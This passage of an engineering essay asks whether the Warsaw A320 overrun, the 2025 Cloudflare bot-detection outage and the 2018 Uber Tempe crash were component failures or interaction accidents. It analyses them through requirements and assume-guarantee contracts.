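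The other way to release the spoilers was for the wheels to turn fast enough. But about three millimetres of water covered the runway, and three of the four main tyres were worn and slid on it. According to Leyman, this kept the wheels from reaching the necessary speed.

This was much like the deadlock between the ELACs. The spoilers could not rise until there was enough weight on the wheels, and while the spoilers were down, the wings' lift kept that weight off the wheels. Unlike the ELAC deadlock, this one ended by itself, because the aircraft kept slowing down and eventually lost enough lift for its weight to settle on the wheels.

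### The assumption that was false

Requirements engineers have a formula that helps to locate the error:

W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which describes what should happen in the world. S is the machine's specification. W is the set of domain assumptions, which are the claims about the world that the designers rely on. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S together. If the machine satisfied S but R was false, then something in W must have been false.

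R has two parts for the thrust reversers. The R and W given here are reconstructions, because the commission described the braking logic but not the reasoning behind it.

| Requirement (R) | Specification (S) | Assumption (W) | Was W true at Warsaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse thrust never works in flight | Lock the reversers unless both shock absorbers are compressed | Both are compressed only when the aircraft is on the ground | Yes |
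| Reverse thrust is available on the runway | Unlock the reversers if both shock absorbers are compressed | Both are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the runway | No, for nine seconds |

The computers satisfied S throughout, but the assumption in the second row was false. The spoilers relied on a slightly weaker assumption, that an aircraft rolling fast along a runway would either compress both shock absorbers or spin the wheels on both legs. This was also false, because the aircraft's speed and bank kept at least one shock absorber from compressing, and water on the runway kept the wheels on at least one leg from spinning.

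A defender of the design could define landing as the moment both legs took the aircraft's weight. W would then be true by definition, but R would no longer give the pilots the means they needed to stop an aircraft already using up the runway.

The formula does not show how to discover a false assumption beforehand. Somebody still has to ask when an aircraft might be on a runway with one leg barely loaded. *The engineering roles of requirements and specification* similarly points out that a reference model by Gunter and colleagues separates what happens in the world from what happens in the machine, but does not show how to use that separation to make sure that a system is valid.

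A lock that opens more easily on the ground may also open more easily in the air. Ladkin calls the A320's lock an "infelicity" rather than an error because the same design could have saved the Lauda Air flight. But an intermediate rule was possible. Leyman notes that the locks on the later Airbus A330 and A340 needed only one main leg and the nose leg to be on the ground. With that rule, the A320's locks would have opened when the nose wheel came down, about three seconds after the first contact.

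### Four lists for one landing

The three questions give different verdicts on Warsaw depending on the list of parts.

| Parts on the list | What the answers show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Landing gear, computers, spoilers, reversers and brakes | All of them did what their specifications required | Component interaction |
| The same equipment and the crew | The crew exceeded the tailwind limit, and the equipment withheld the brakes as designed | Mixed |
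| The same equipment, the crew and the specification of the locks | The specification rested on a false assumption, and the equipment carried it out | Component failure |
| The aircraft as a single part, and the crew | The crew landed the aircraft outside its limits, where nobody had required it to stop in time | Component failure |

The last row treats the locks as part of the aircraft, so the aircraft is now like the brakes of the driver who braked too late. This is close to the conclusion of the commission, which named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that the design of the braking system and gaps in the manual had also affected what the crew did.

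Leyman's calculations best support the mixed verdict. At the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual, and with the wings level, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,225 metres. If the crew had flown as they did but without the braking delay, it would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just within the 2,830 metres that Leyman counts as available. So the accident needed both the crew's departure from the limits and the delay. The second result is less certain, because the margin is only 85 metres and Leyman had to estimate some of the inputs.

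Listing the crew as a component that failed does not settle how much they were to blame. Ladkin's earlier discussion of the accident (1996) separates responsibility from blame. A captain is legally responsible for a flight, but these pilots had an inaccurate wind report, and their manual gave them no way to work out how much more runway they would need at the higher speed. However, the commission found that a cockpit display showed the tailwind and that the crew could still have broken off the landing.

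### Whether the distinction is arbitrary

One landing can receive three different verdicts, so a critic may conclude that the distinction describes the analyst rather than the accident. Ladkin accepts that people choose their classifications but denies that this makes the results arbitrary. Once an analyst has fixed the parts and their requirements, anyone can check the verdict. Similarly, you can choose any two whole numbers that add up to 30, but adding both to 70 always gives 100. Some lists are also wrong, like the one that left out the computers controlling the wing panels.

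Ladkin's 1996 discussion is closer to the critic's view. Ladkin writes that the number of parts "depends on whim", but that it is always worth separating the requirements, the physical parts, and the layers of software and hardware design between them. This is because physical parts break, and an engineer can in principle prove that a design meets its requirements, but there is generally no proof that the requirements cover everything people want. The line between software and hardware matters less. Ladkin cites Peter Mellor of City University, who remarked that Airbus could have changed the Warsaw logic in the software or fitted switches that needed less weight to trigger.

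People can still choose a list of parts after the accident because they like the verdict it gives. A manufacturer might prefer to list the aircraft as one part, and an airline might prefer to leave out the crew. The obvious safeguard is to set the list beforehand according to who builds, buys and changes each part. Ladkin's 1999 report calls this method provenance, and notes that hardware comes from manufacturers, software from programmers, and pilots from flight schools.

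At Warsaw these divisions existed long before the flight. Messier-Bugatti made the brake control unit, CFM made the engines, and Airbus assembled the aircraft. Lufthansa supplied the pilots and their manual, and others provided the runway and the wind reports. A specification normally belongs to whoever builds the part it describes, so this method gives no reason to list a specification separately from its part. When the equipment and the crew are listed separately, the verdict is mixed.

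Listing parts by owner also draws attention to the places where one owner's parts meet another's. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots to the normal approach speed in windshear, but Lufthansa's allowed 20. By Leyman's estimate, the braking logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal speed, so the safety margin was eight knots under Airbus's rule and three under Lufthansa's. Abadi and Lamport give the general principle that anyone who specifies a part without knowing exactly where others will use it must state their assumptions about its surroundings.

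A list based on ownership, however, depends on whose purchases the analyst considers. Lufthansa bought the whole aircraft, which gives the last row of the table, while Airbus bought a brake unit and engines. Similarly, a company that rents a language model gets one part, though the company that trained it can change many parts of it. For comparing accidents, it seems best to list separately the parts that different groups could have changed independently, and to list an interface only if some group was in charge of it.

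Even a clear division of ownership may leave duties unclear. *Component Reliability and System Safety* (Ladkin, 2018) describes an intruder who used an administrator's stolen login to break into a computer belonging to Ladkin's research group and destroyed three gigabytes of files. The group ran its own computers, and the university ran the network that connected them. Ladkin believed the university had agreed to keep unauthorised users off the network, and the group had based its security policy on that. When Ladkin telephoned to report the breach, the network's administrator replied that they couldn't do everything and that the group should have taken better precautions. Nobody disputed who owned which part, but without a record of the agreement, we can't determine whether this was a component failure accident or a component interaction accident.

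## The Cloudflare outage of 2025 and an assumption nobody had written down

A gap like the one between Ladkin's research group and the university's network can also exist between systems that one company's engineers built. On 18 November 2025, such a gap made thousands of websites partly or wholly unreachable for about three hours.

Cloudflare runs a network in hundreds of cities that passes requests between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*, Gergely Orosz lists ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify, Uber and X among the services affected by the outage. The problem reached the network through a machine-learning system that detects bots, although the learned model itself did not malfunction.

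### From a permission to an outage

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem within a day. Its bot detector scores every request by how likely it is to have come from a program rather than a person, and customers use the scores to decide which requests to block. The detector's model bases each score on individual traits of the request, called *features*, which are listed in a file. Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network.

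A database query produces the list by selecting the names and types of all the columns in a table called "http_requests_features". The database system spreads its data over many machines. Within it, a database called "default" presents whole tables, and another called "r0" holds the underlying pieces. Until that morning, a user who asked for a list of columns saw only those in "default".

At 11:05 UTC engineers began to deploy a change that made the tables in "r0" visible too. Queries had been running through a shared system account, and the engineers wanted them to run under individual accounts so that one user's bad query could not affect everyone else. Users already had implicit access to "r0", and the change only made that access explicit. But the query named a table without naming a database, so it now returned the columns from "r0" as well, and the number of rows more than doubled.

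The software that loaded the file could take at most 200 features. It reserved memory for them in advance, which made it faster and limited its memory use. The model used about 60, so the limit seemed high enough. The new file contained more than 200, and at about 11:20 visitors began to see error pages.

According to the post-mortem, the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 rows gives only 120, and the number of rows would have had to grow more than 3.3 times to pass 200. The post-mortem does not explain this discrepancy. It matters because a file of 120 rows, half of them duplicates, would have passed the check. The limit protected the machines' memory, but a wrong file could still get through if it was small enough.

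The fault also came and went. The new permissions reached the database cluster gradually, and every five minutes the query ran on some part of it. If that part already had the new permissions, the query produced a bad file; otherwise it produced a good one. Each file spread quickly across the network, so the whole network failed and recovered together. If a fraction *f* of the cluster had the new permissions and the query ran on a random part, each new file had a chance *f* of being bad. The chance that two consecutive files differed, one good and one bad, was 2*f*(1 − *f*), which was one half when the deployment was halfway through. Once the whole cluster had the new permissions, every new file was bad and the network stayed down.

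Internal errors rarely behave like this, and the engineers first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down at the same time by coincidence. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that experienced operators often diagnose a fault by recognising its pattern, which is much harder when the symptoms keep disappearing. At 13:37 the engineers began to focus on restoring an earlier version of the file. They had it on all the machines by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

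Deploying the permissions gradually didn't help, although people release changes in stages so that they can stop when something breaks. A reply to the essay *Robust Software Isn't About Error Handling* explains that a staged release works only if whoever is releasing the change learns of the damage, and here the database being changed kept working while other software crashed.

### The same file in two proxies

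Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. A proxy here is the software that handles every request on its way to a website. Both versions received the same bad file, so the outage accidentally tested how each would respond to it.

FL2 crashed. It was written in Rust, a language in which a function that may fail returns either a result or an error. According to Orosz's reconstruction, one function probably counted the features, found too many and returned an error. The code that called it then used an instruction named "unwrap", which extracts the result if there is one and otherwise makes the program *panic*, or stop abruptly. Customers on FL2 saw error pages for all traffic that depended on the bot detector.

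FL kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore turned away many real people, while customers whose rules did not use the scores were unaffected.

FL did less damage, but a customer would have found its error harder to recognise, because a sudden run of zero scores looks like a surge in bot traffic. Surfing Complexity favours explicit limits because a crash at least leaves a message, although this one reported only an unwrap on an error value, without naming the file or the limit. Gergely Orosz estimates that recording the original error, with an alert for sudden increases, would have saved at least an hour.

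We need a statement of what the loader had to do with a file of more than 200 features before we can say that FL passed the test and FL2 failed it, or that stopping was the correct behaviour for FL2 when it could not do its job.

### Assumptions, guarantees and three routes to a loss

Engineers who assemble cars and aircraft from many suppliers' parts have a method for writing such statements. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) describe it at length in *Contracts for System Design*. They say that a recurring cause of failures between suppliers and their customers is an incomplete description of the conditions in which a part must work. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, defines an *assume-guarantee contract* as a statement of what is assumed about a part's environment and what the part must do if those assumptions hold.

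Each part *i* has an assumption *A*ᵢ and a guarantee *G*ᵢ. The part satisfies its contract if *G*ᵢ holds whenever *A*ᵢ holds. If *A*ᵢ is false, as it was for the brakes when the driver braked too late, the part satisfies its contract whatever it does.

If every part of a system has a contract, and the surroundings count as a part, a loss can happen in only three ways.

1. Some part broke its contract, so that *A*ᵢ was true and *G*ᵢ was false.
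2. No part broke its contract, but some *A*ᵢ was false. Something another part did must have made it false, and since that part kept its own contract, its output was permitted.
3. No part broke its contract and every *A*ᵢ was true. Then every *G*ᵢ was true as well, and the loss happened anyway. The guarantees *G*₁, *G*₂, …, *G*ₙ were together too weak to imply safety.

A broken guarantee is a component failure, as with the burst tank. The case is mixed if the loss also needed an unsafe interaction among other parts. If every part kept its contract, the loss was a component interaction accident, whether an assumption was false or the guarantees were too weak. At Warsaw, an assumption behind the A320's locks was false because the runway was wet and the aircraft was banked. The English reactor would be an example of weak guarantees if the gearbox really had been short of oil, because no part's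 contract ruled out having catalyst in the reactor without enough cooling.

When a part's assumption is false, the part may output anything, which can make the next part's assumption false too. The dependencies can also be circular, as in Abadi and Lamport's two small programs, where each needs the other's number to change first.

The method is meant to expose such gaps before anyone builds the system. Engineers compare each part's assumptions with what the other parts guarantee, and if nothing guarantees an assumption, they have found a problem. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives a formula for combining contracts. Under this formula, the combined system guarantees everything its parts guarantee, and it assumes whatever the parts need and do not already secure for one another. An assumption that no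 part meets therefore stays in the combined contract as a requirement on the system's environment.

### Contracts for the query, the file and the loader

Cloudflare has not published specifications for the systems involved, so the contracts below are reconstructions from the post-mortem.

| Part or interface | Assumption | Guarantee | On 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | The user has permission to look | List every matching column that the user may see | Guarantee kept |
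| Query | The list covers only the "default" database | Return each feature once | Assumption false |
| Feature file | The query returns each feature once | Contain at most 200 features and no duplicates | Assumption false |
| Loader | The file contains at most 200 features | Load them so that the model can score every request | Assumption false |
| Core of the proxy | The bot detector always returns a score | Pass on legitimate requests | Assumption false on FL2 |

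A file does nothing by itself, and nothing in the post-mortem shows that anyone was responsible for this one as an interface. Its row in the table is the interface specification that the people on either side could have used. It states what the query's developers had to guarantee and what the loader's developers could expect.

Under these contracts, the outage took the second route several times. The change made the database return a more complete list, as intended. That made the query's assumption false, which in turn made the next part's assumption false, and so on down the table to the visitors.

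The query and the loader together depend on "r0" staying hidden. As long as the list covers only "default", the query returns about 60 features and the loader works. The danger was hard to see because someone maintaining the loader would have had little reason to think about database permissions, and someone changing those permissions would have had little reason to look inside a bot detector. Adding a condition that restricted the query to "default" would have removed the dependence.

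The post-mortem says that people had made assumptions in the past about what such a query would return, and it mentions no document that stated them. The loader's programmers had written its limit of 200 into the code, but code in one program is a poor way to inform programmers working on another. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* treats the file as a protocol, an agreed format in which two services communicate, and asks whether Cloudflare had specified it well, whether engineers on both sides knew the specification, and how the company checked that their programs complied. Parts of one AI system can also differ silently in numerical precision, as happened in 2025 in the software that serves the language model Claude.

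How an analyst fills in an unwritten assumption can determine whether a component broke its contract. If the analyst takes the loader's contract to have no conditions, the loader had to work with any file, and it broke the contract by crashing. The analyst can instead take the limit of 200 in the code as the assumption, in which case the contract permitted the crash. The theory explains what follows from each reading but gives no reason to prefer one, because it deals with written contracts.

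### Whether the loader was defective

Many programmers who read the post-mortem blamed the unwrap, and their argument is strong. The software detected that the file was too large, so someone had anticipated this condition, but the software still stopped serving websites because it could not update a bot detector.

BurntSushi's *Using unwrap() in Rust is Okay* gives a rule for deciding which code is at fault when a Rust program panics. A correct program does not panic, so every panic reveals a bug. If a function panics because its caller ignored a documented precondition, the bug is in the caller. Otherwise, it is in the function that panicked. Cloudflare's accounts mention no documented precondition, so by this rule the bug was in the loader.

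The Rust Book's *To panic! or Not to panic!* partly supports both sides. It advises programmers to return an error when malformed data is an expected possibility, but it allows a panic when something unexpected has broken an assumption that the rest of the code relies on. It also allows code that would panic on an error the programmer knows cannot occur, such as a parsing error in an IP address typed directly into the program. The loader's programmers may have thought they were in that position, because the file came from their own company and used less than a third of the space allowed for it. But the address in the example can change only if somebody edits that line of code, whereas the feature file depended on a database that other people could reconfigure.

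Nobody outside Cloudflare knows whether the programmer reasoned this way. Surfing Complexity notes that the post-mortem doesn't describe what the programmer was thinking, and asks readers not to assume that the programmer was sloppy.

Bertrand Meyer, who popularised software contracts, thinks the fault was a lack of them. In *CloudFlare outage*, Meyer (2025) writes that programmers should state such constraints in the code, monitor them and catch violations. But FL2 did monitor this constraint, and it responded to the violation by crashing. Programmers who add a check must also decide what the program does when the check fails, and here that decision was wrong.

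The argument for an interaction accident begins with that decision. Marc Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *What Now?* that nobody can make it by looking at one program. He asks whether many machines are likely to fail together, whether another layer of the system can handle the failures, and whether the program can sensibly continue. If one machine in a thousand crashes because its memory is faulty, crashing works well because other machines take over while someone replaces it. At Cloudflare every machine received the same file, so the spare machines crashed too, and any replacement would have loaded the file and crashed as well. The same line of code could have been harmless in a company that tested each file on a few machines first.

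*Robust Software Isn't About Error Handling* goes further and argues that no error handler could have repaired the damage. By the time the loader found the problem, the list was already longer than the memory reserved for it. The program could have reported the error and stopped anyway, or enlarged the memory and perhaps run out elsewhere. This overlooks the simple option of rejecting the new file and continuing to use the old one. A bot detector with features from five minutes earlier would have worked almost as well. The essay is right that the programmer of a single function could not have provided this fallback alone, because some part of the system has to keep the old file and switch back to it.

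*An FP Practitioner's Perspective on the Cloudflare Feature-File Outage*, a software developer's blog post, states that each component behaved according to its local contract and that the outage came from how the contracts fitted together. On this account, the outage was a component interaction accident, which matches the table above. But the contracts in the table are reconstructions, and the assumption someone attributes to the loader after the accident determines whether the outage counts as a component failure or an interaction accident.

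Appealing to what people intended, as Avižienis and colleagues would, doesn't help either. Nobody intended a bot detector to take down the websites it protects. But for Mars Polar Lander, a written rule showed that engineers had thought about false landing signals. For the loader, the only comparable evidence is the limit itself. It shows that somebody had thought about files that were too large, but it doesn't show what they wanted to happen next.

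Counting fewer parts doesn't remove the difficulty. The loader and the code that generated the file both belonged to Bot Management, so an analyst could treat them as one part. That part stopped working, but whether it failed depends on whether its makers were entitled to assume that "r0" would stay hidden, and no published document settles that either.

The three-question test therefore stops at its second question, leaving the type of accident undetermined. Under Leveson's rule that there is no failure without a requirement, this would be an interaction accident by default. A single sentence written before the outage could settle the classification. If a specification had said that the file would never contain more than 200 features, the loader's behavior would have been acceptable, and the outage would have been a component interaction accident. If it had instead required the loader to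 keep traffic flowing whatever the file contained, the outage would have been a component failure accident.

### What Cloudflare changed

On the day of the outage, Cloudflare listed four remedies, none of which changed the query. Seventeen days later, another outage affected 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Again, a configuration change reached the whole network within seconds and exposed code that could not handle it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a larger programme of repairs, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 that the programme was complete. The repairs rest on different explanations of what had gone wrong.

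| Change | Verdict it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Forbid unwrap in Rust code, except in tests and build scripts | Component failure, because the loader's code was defective |
| Check the company's own configuration files as strictly as files from users | Undetermined, because nobody had said what the loader must tolerate |
| Keep using the last good configuration if the new one is unreadable | Undetermined, because nobody had said what the loader must do instead |
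| Review the contracts at the interfaces between critical services | Component interaction |
| Release configuration in stages and reverse it automatically if errors rise | None, because this limits the damage from any bad change |

Cloudflare enforces the first two rules with AI systems that review every change to its code. It says that with such rules in place, reviewers would have rejected the code behind both outages before it reached the network. That is plausible for the crash in FL2, but the ban on unwrap would not have helped customers on FL, where no program crashed and every visitor looked like a bot. The loader would have needed to reject the file and go back to the previous one to protect them.

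Stricter checking has a practical advantage over the other repairs, because a team can make its loader tolerate more kinds of file without asking anyone else to change anything. In contract theory, a new contract *refines* an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so a component that satisfies the new contract also satisfies the old one. This is why engineers so often repair one component after an accident that arose from interactions between several, and why the location of the repair is poor evidence of the kind of accident.

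In the interface review, engineers assume that something will go wrong at each interface and choose a reasonable response. Cloudflare named two places where this would probably have spared its customers. The loader could have used a validated set of default features, and the proxy's core could have let requests through with a rough classification when the bot detector crashed.

However, letting requests through is not always the right choice. Cloudflare Access, a product that checks people's identity before they can use a company's internal applications, also depended on the proxy. During the outage, most people who tried to log in got an error page and could not reach the application behind it. Blocking requests made public websites unavailable, but for the owners of private applications it was an inconvenience that kept intruders out. Cloudflare's engineers now have to decide separately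 for each product whether to let requests through after a crash, and record the decision.

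## The Uber crash in Tempe and learned perception without a full requirement

One sentence in a specification would have settled whether Cloudflare's loader failed, but such a sentence is much harder to write for software that recognises pedestrians, because engineers train it on examples instead of telling it what a pedestrian looks like. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car controlled by an automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

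The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added a driving system it was still developing. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash and reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

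### From detection to impact

The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle, or "other" if it could not identify the object. It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to drive along that lane.

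Two rules in this design mattered in the Tempe crash. When the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's past positions. It also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | Did Uber design this behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman about 107 metres ahead, and the software classed her as a vehicle | No, the class was wrong |
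| 5.2 | Lidar detected her, and the software classed her as "other" and assumed she was stationary | The class was wrong, but the assumption was designed |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Her class alternated between vehicle and "other", and each change discarded her past positions | The alternation was not designed, but the discarding was |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Her class changed to bicycle, and the software predicted that the bicycle would travel along the lane next to the car's | Yes, given the class |
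| 1.5 | Her class changed back to "other". She was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around a stationary object | Yes, given the class |
| 1.2 | Her class changed to bicycle again, and she was directly in the car's path. It was too late to steer around her, and the software suppressed braking for one second | Yes |
| 0.2 | The suppression ended. The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Yes |
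| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel | No, the operator should have been watching the road |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). She had been walking across the road the whole time, but until 1.2 seconds before the impact the software predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

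### Braking that the design held back

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to give it time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

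When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 miles per hour) and, judging from the recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the permitted braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, the car needed 19.3² / (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, to stop, so it could not have stopped in time. Braking at that rate immediately would still have cut the impact speed to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (18 miles per hour).

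Uber limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up, which was longer than the time left. Even without the suppression, the hardest braking that Uber permitted would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour. After the crash Uber raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 miles per hour. These figures leave out the gentle slowing that had already begun for a planned turn, so the true speeds would have been a little lower.

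The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. This system switched off whenever Uber's was driving, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

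The simulation probably slightly overstates how well Volvo's system would have performed, because it assumed ideal sensors. The system was also designed to protect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 miles per hour, and the car was travelling at about 44. However, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

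That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. Uber prohibited phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react.

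People are very bad at watching for rare faults in automation, and the NTSB cites research showing that they get worse as the faults become rarer. A backup has to be independent of what it backs up, and an operator is not independent of the software if they have stopped paying attention because it is usually right. Uber had also removed the second employee from each car about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely watched the videos of operators.

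### The pedestrian away from the crosswalk

The NTSB found that the design did not consider people who cross outside a crosswalk. Its final report and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, both give this as the reason the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

The NTSB's description of the design suggests that the gap was in path prediction. The software could recognise pedestrians anywhere, but it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to those away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, as long as it kept classing them as pedestrians. The missing goal does not explain why it classed a woman as a vehicle, and a rule about jaywalking pedestrians would not have helped her when the software classed her as a bicycle.

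The rule that discarded past positions probably did more harm, because those positions showed something moving steadily across the road, whatever it was. Uber changed both rules after the crash. In a simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show which change prevented the crash.

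Other people at Uber knew about jaywalkers. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Near the crash site, a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, in effect leaving the problem to the operator. Engineers on the Mars Polar Lander project had likewise learned about false signals from the legs, but this knowledge did not reach the programmers.

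As at Warsaw, the design relied on an assumption that was not always true. Arizona law gave the assumption some support by requiring pedestrians on this stretch to use the crosswalks, but it also required drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians on any road. The designer of a car has to account for what people actually do, as well as what the law requires of them.

### A requirement that permits a miss

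Applying the three-question test requires knowing what each part had to do, and the usual evidence of this is missing for a learned classifier. According to *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a chapter in a report from the US National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. This set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar reading. For anything between the examples, engineers have to assume that similar inputs should receive similar answers.

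If Uber's examples included people pushing bicycles at night, they are some evidence that the classifier was required to recognise this woman. Otherwise, they set no requirement for her case.

Engineers can add a statistical requirement, which affects what counts as a failure. Suppose a company requires its detector to find 99.9 percent of pedestrians. In a year, its cars pass a million pedestrians, with the following results.

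| Where the pedestrians were | Number | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At crosswalks | 990,000 | 198 | 99.98% |
| Elsewhere, at night | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 698 | 99.93% |

Suppose a car hits one of the 698 people whom the detector missed. The detector met its requirement, which allowed 1,000 misses. Suppose also that the steering and braking software was required to avoid every pedestrian the detector reported, and that it did so. This was a component interaction accident, because every part met its requirements and no other part was required to deal with the detector's misses.

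Now suppose the company had required 99.9 percent in each situation separately. The requirement would have allowed only ten misses at night away from crosswalks, but the detector had 500. If the car hit one of those 500 people, the same collision would now look like a component failure accident, even though the detector was unchanged.

Even then, nobody can tell whether this person was among the ten whom the detector was allowed to miss. If a detector misses a fraction *q* of pedestrians and its requirement allows a fraction *r*, the excess makes up 1 − *r*/*q* of its misses. Here that is 98 percent, so the breach very probably explains the accident. If the detector had missed only 0.2 percent of pedestrians, the excess would make up 50 percent of its misses, and investigators could prove that the detector had broken its requirement but not that the breach had caused the collision.

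It also matters whether the requirement applies to single images or to whole encounters with a pedestrian, because misses are not independent. Whatever makes a person hard to recognise in one image is usually still there in the next. Suppose a car took ten images a second and had a 0.001 chance of missing a person in each. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in every image for five seconds would be 0.001⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Uber's software observed the woman for more than five seconds without once classing her as a pedestrian.

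Testing can confirm a requirement like this only if it is fairly modest. To be 95 percent confident that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, a tester needs a random sample of about 3,000 pedestrians with no misses, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to establish the rate expected of critical aircraft systems, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Aircraft makers instead rely mainly on a detailed understanding of how a design works, which engineers do not have for a large neural network.

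Another chapter of the same report, the National Academies' *Engineering Safety-Critical Systems in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025), contrasts the one-in-a-billion rate with a 5 percent error rate that counts as excellent on a well-known image recognition test. The comparison is loose, because one rate is per hour and the other is per image. But the gap is so wide that it is hard to dispute the conclusion that the rest of the system has to handle the classifier's errors.

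### How the standards divide the problem

The car industry has separate standards for parts that malfunction and parts that work as intended but not well enough. ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), came out four years after the Tempe crash and covers hazards caused by insufficient specification or performance. It excludes faults covered by ISO 26262.

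ISO 21448 applies to production vehicles, so it would not have covered Uber's prototype, but its terms fit the crash well. The system did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, which was an insufficiency of specification. It also kept changing the pedestrian's class, which was an insufficiency of performance. In the invented example, using a single figure for all situations is an insufficiency of specification, and each miss shows an insufficiency of performance.

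These terms let engineers address a hazard before anyone has settled whether a part failed. ISO says that an acceptable level of safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies. But ISO's distinction between failures and insufficiencies doesn't match Leveson's distinction between component failure and component interaction accidents. A single part can have an insufficiency of performance without any unsafe interaction, and an incomplete specification can lead to either kind of accident.

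The line can also be hard to find in a learned component. A wrong classification may come from a programming error, a mislabelled training example or a situation that the examples did not cover. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, avoids some of this difficulty by treating the causes together. Its scope for AI in production vehicles includes insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, along with interactions with AI outside the vehicle.

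ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses AI and functional safety more generally. The National Academies report that the committee responsible acknowledges that many older standards do not directly consider machine learning. Some standards forbid certain uses of it. Established safeguards against software errors start from a written specification, so they generally do not suit components developed from data. The newer standards ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both still in their first editions, and ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025.

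The National Academies suggest that engineers write better requirements by first listing the situations in which the system has to work, such as a right turn across a crosswalk. They would then set an accuracy target and collect training data for each situation, with stricter targets where a miss would do more harm. In the invented example, this would have exposed the 500 misses at night.

They also recommend that a car respond cautiously when it is uncertain. If it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down as it approaches and keep well away from anything unfamiliar that might move. Uber's software instead assumed that unidentified objects would stay still. A requirement to be cautious is much easier to write than a complete description of a pedestrian, because it applies when the classifier can't identify an object.

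### Whether every missed pedestrian is a failure

Someone could reasonably object that this analysis overcomplicates a simple matter. The software had a class called "pedestrian", a pedestrian was in front of the car, and the software put her in other classes. The "pedestrian" class existed before the crash and is evidence of what the engineers intended.

Bloomfield and Rushby's definition of failure supports this objection, because it includes any departure from behaviour that people have specified or "implicitly expected". They accept that components working correctly can together cause accidents, but they consider current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure. They attribute the changing classifications in Tempe to a particularly poor method of combining sensor data.

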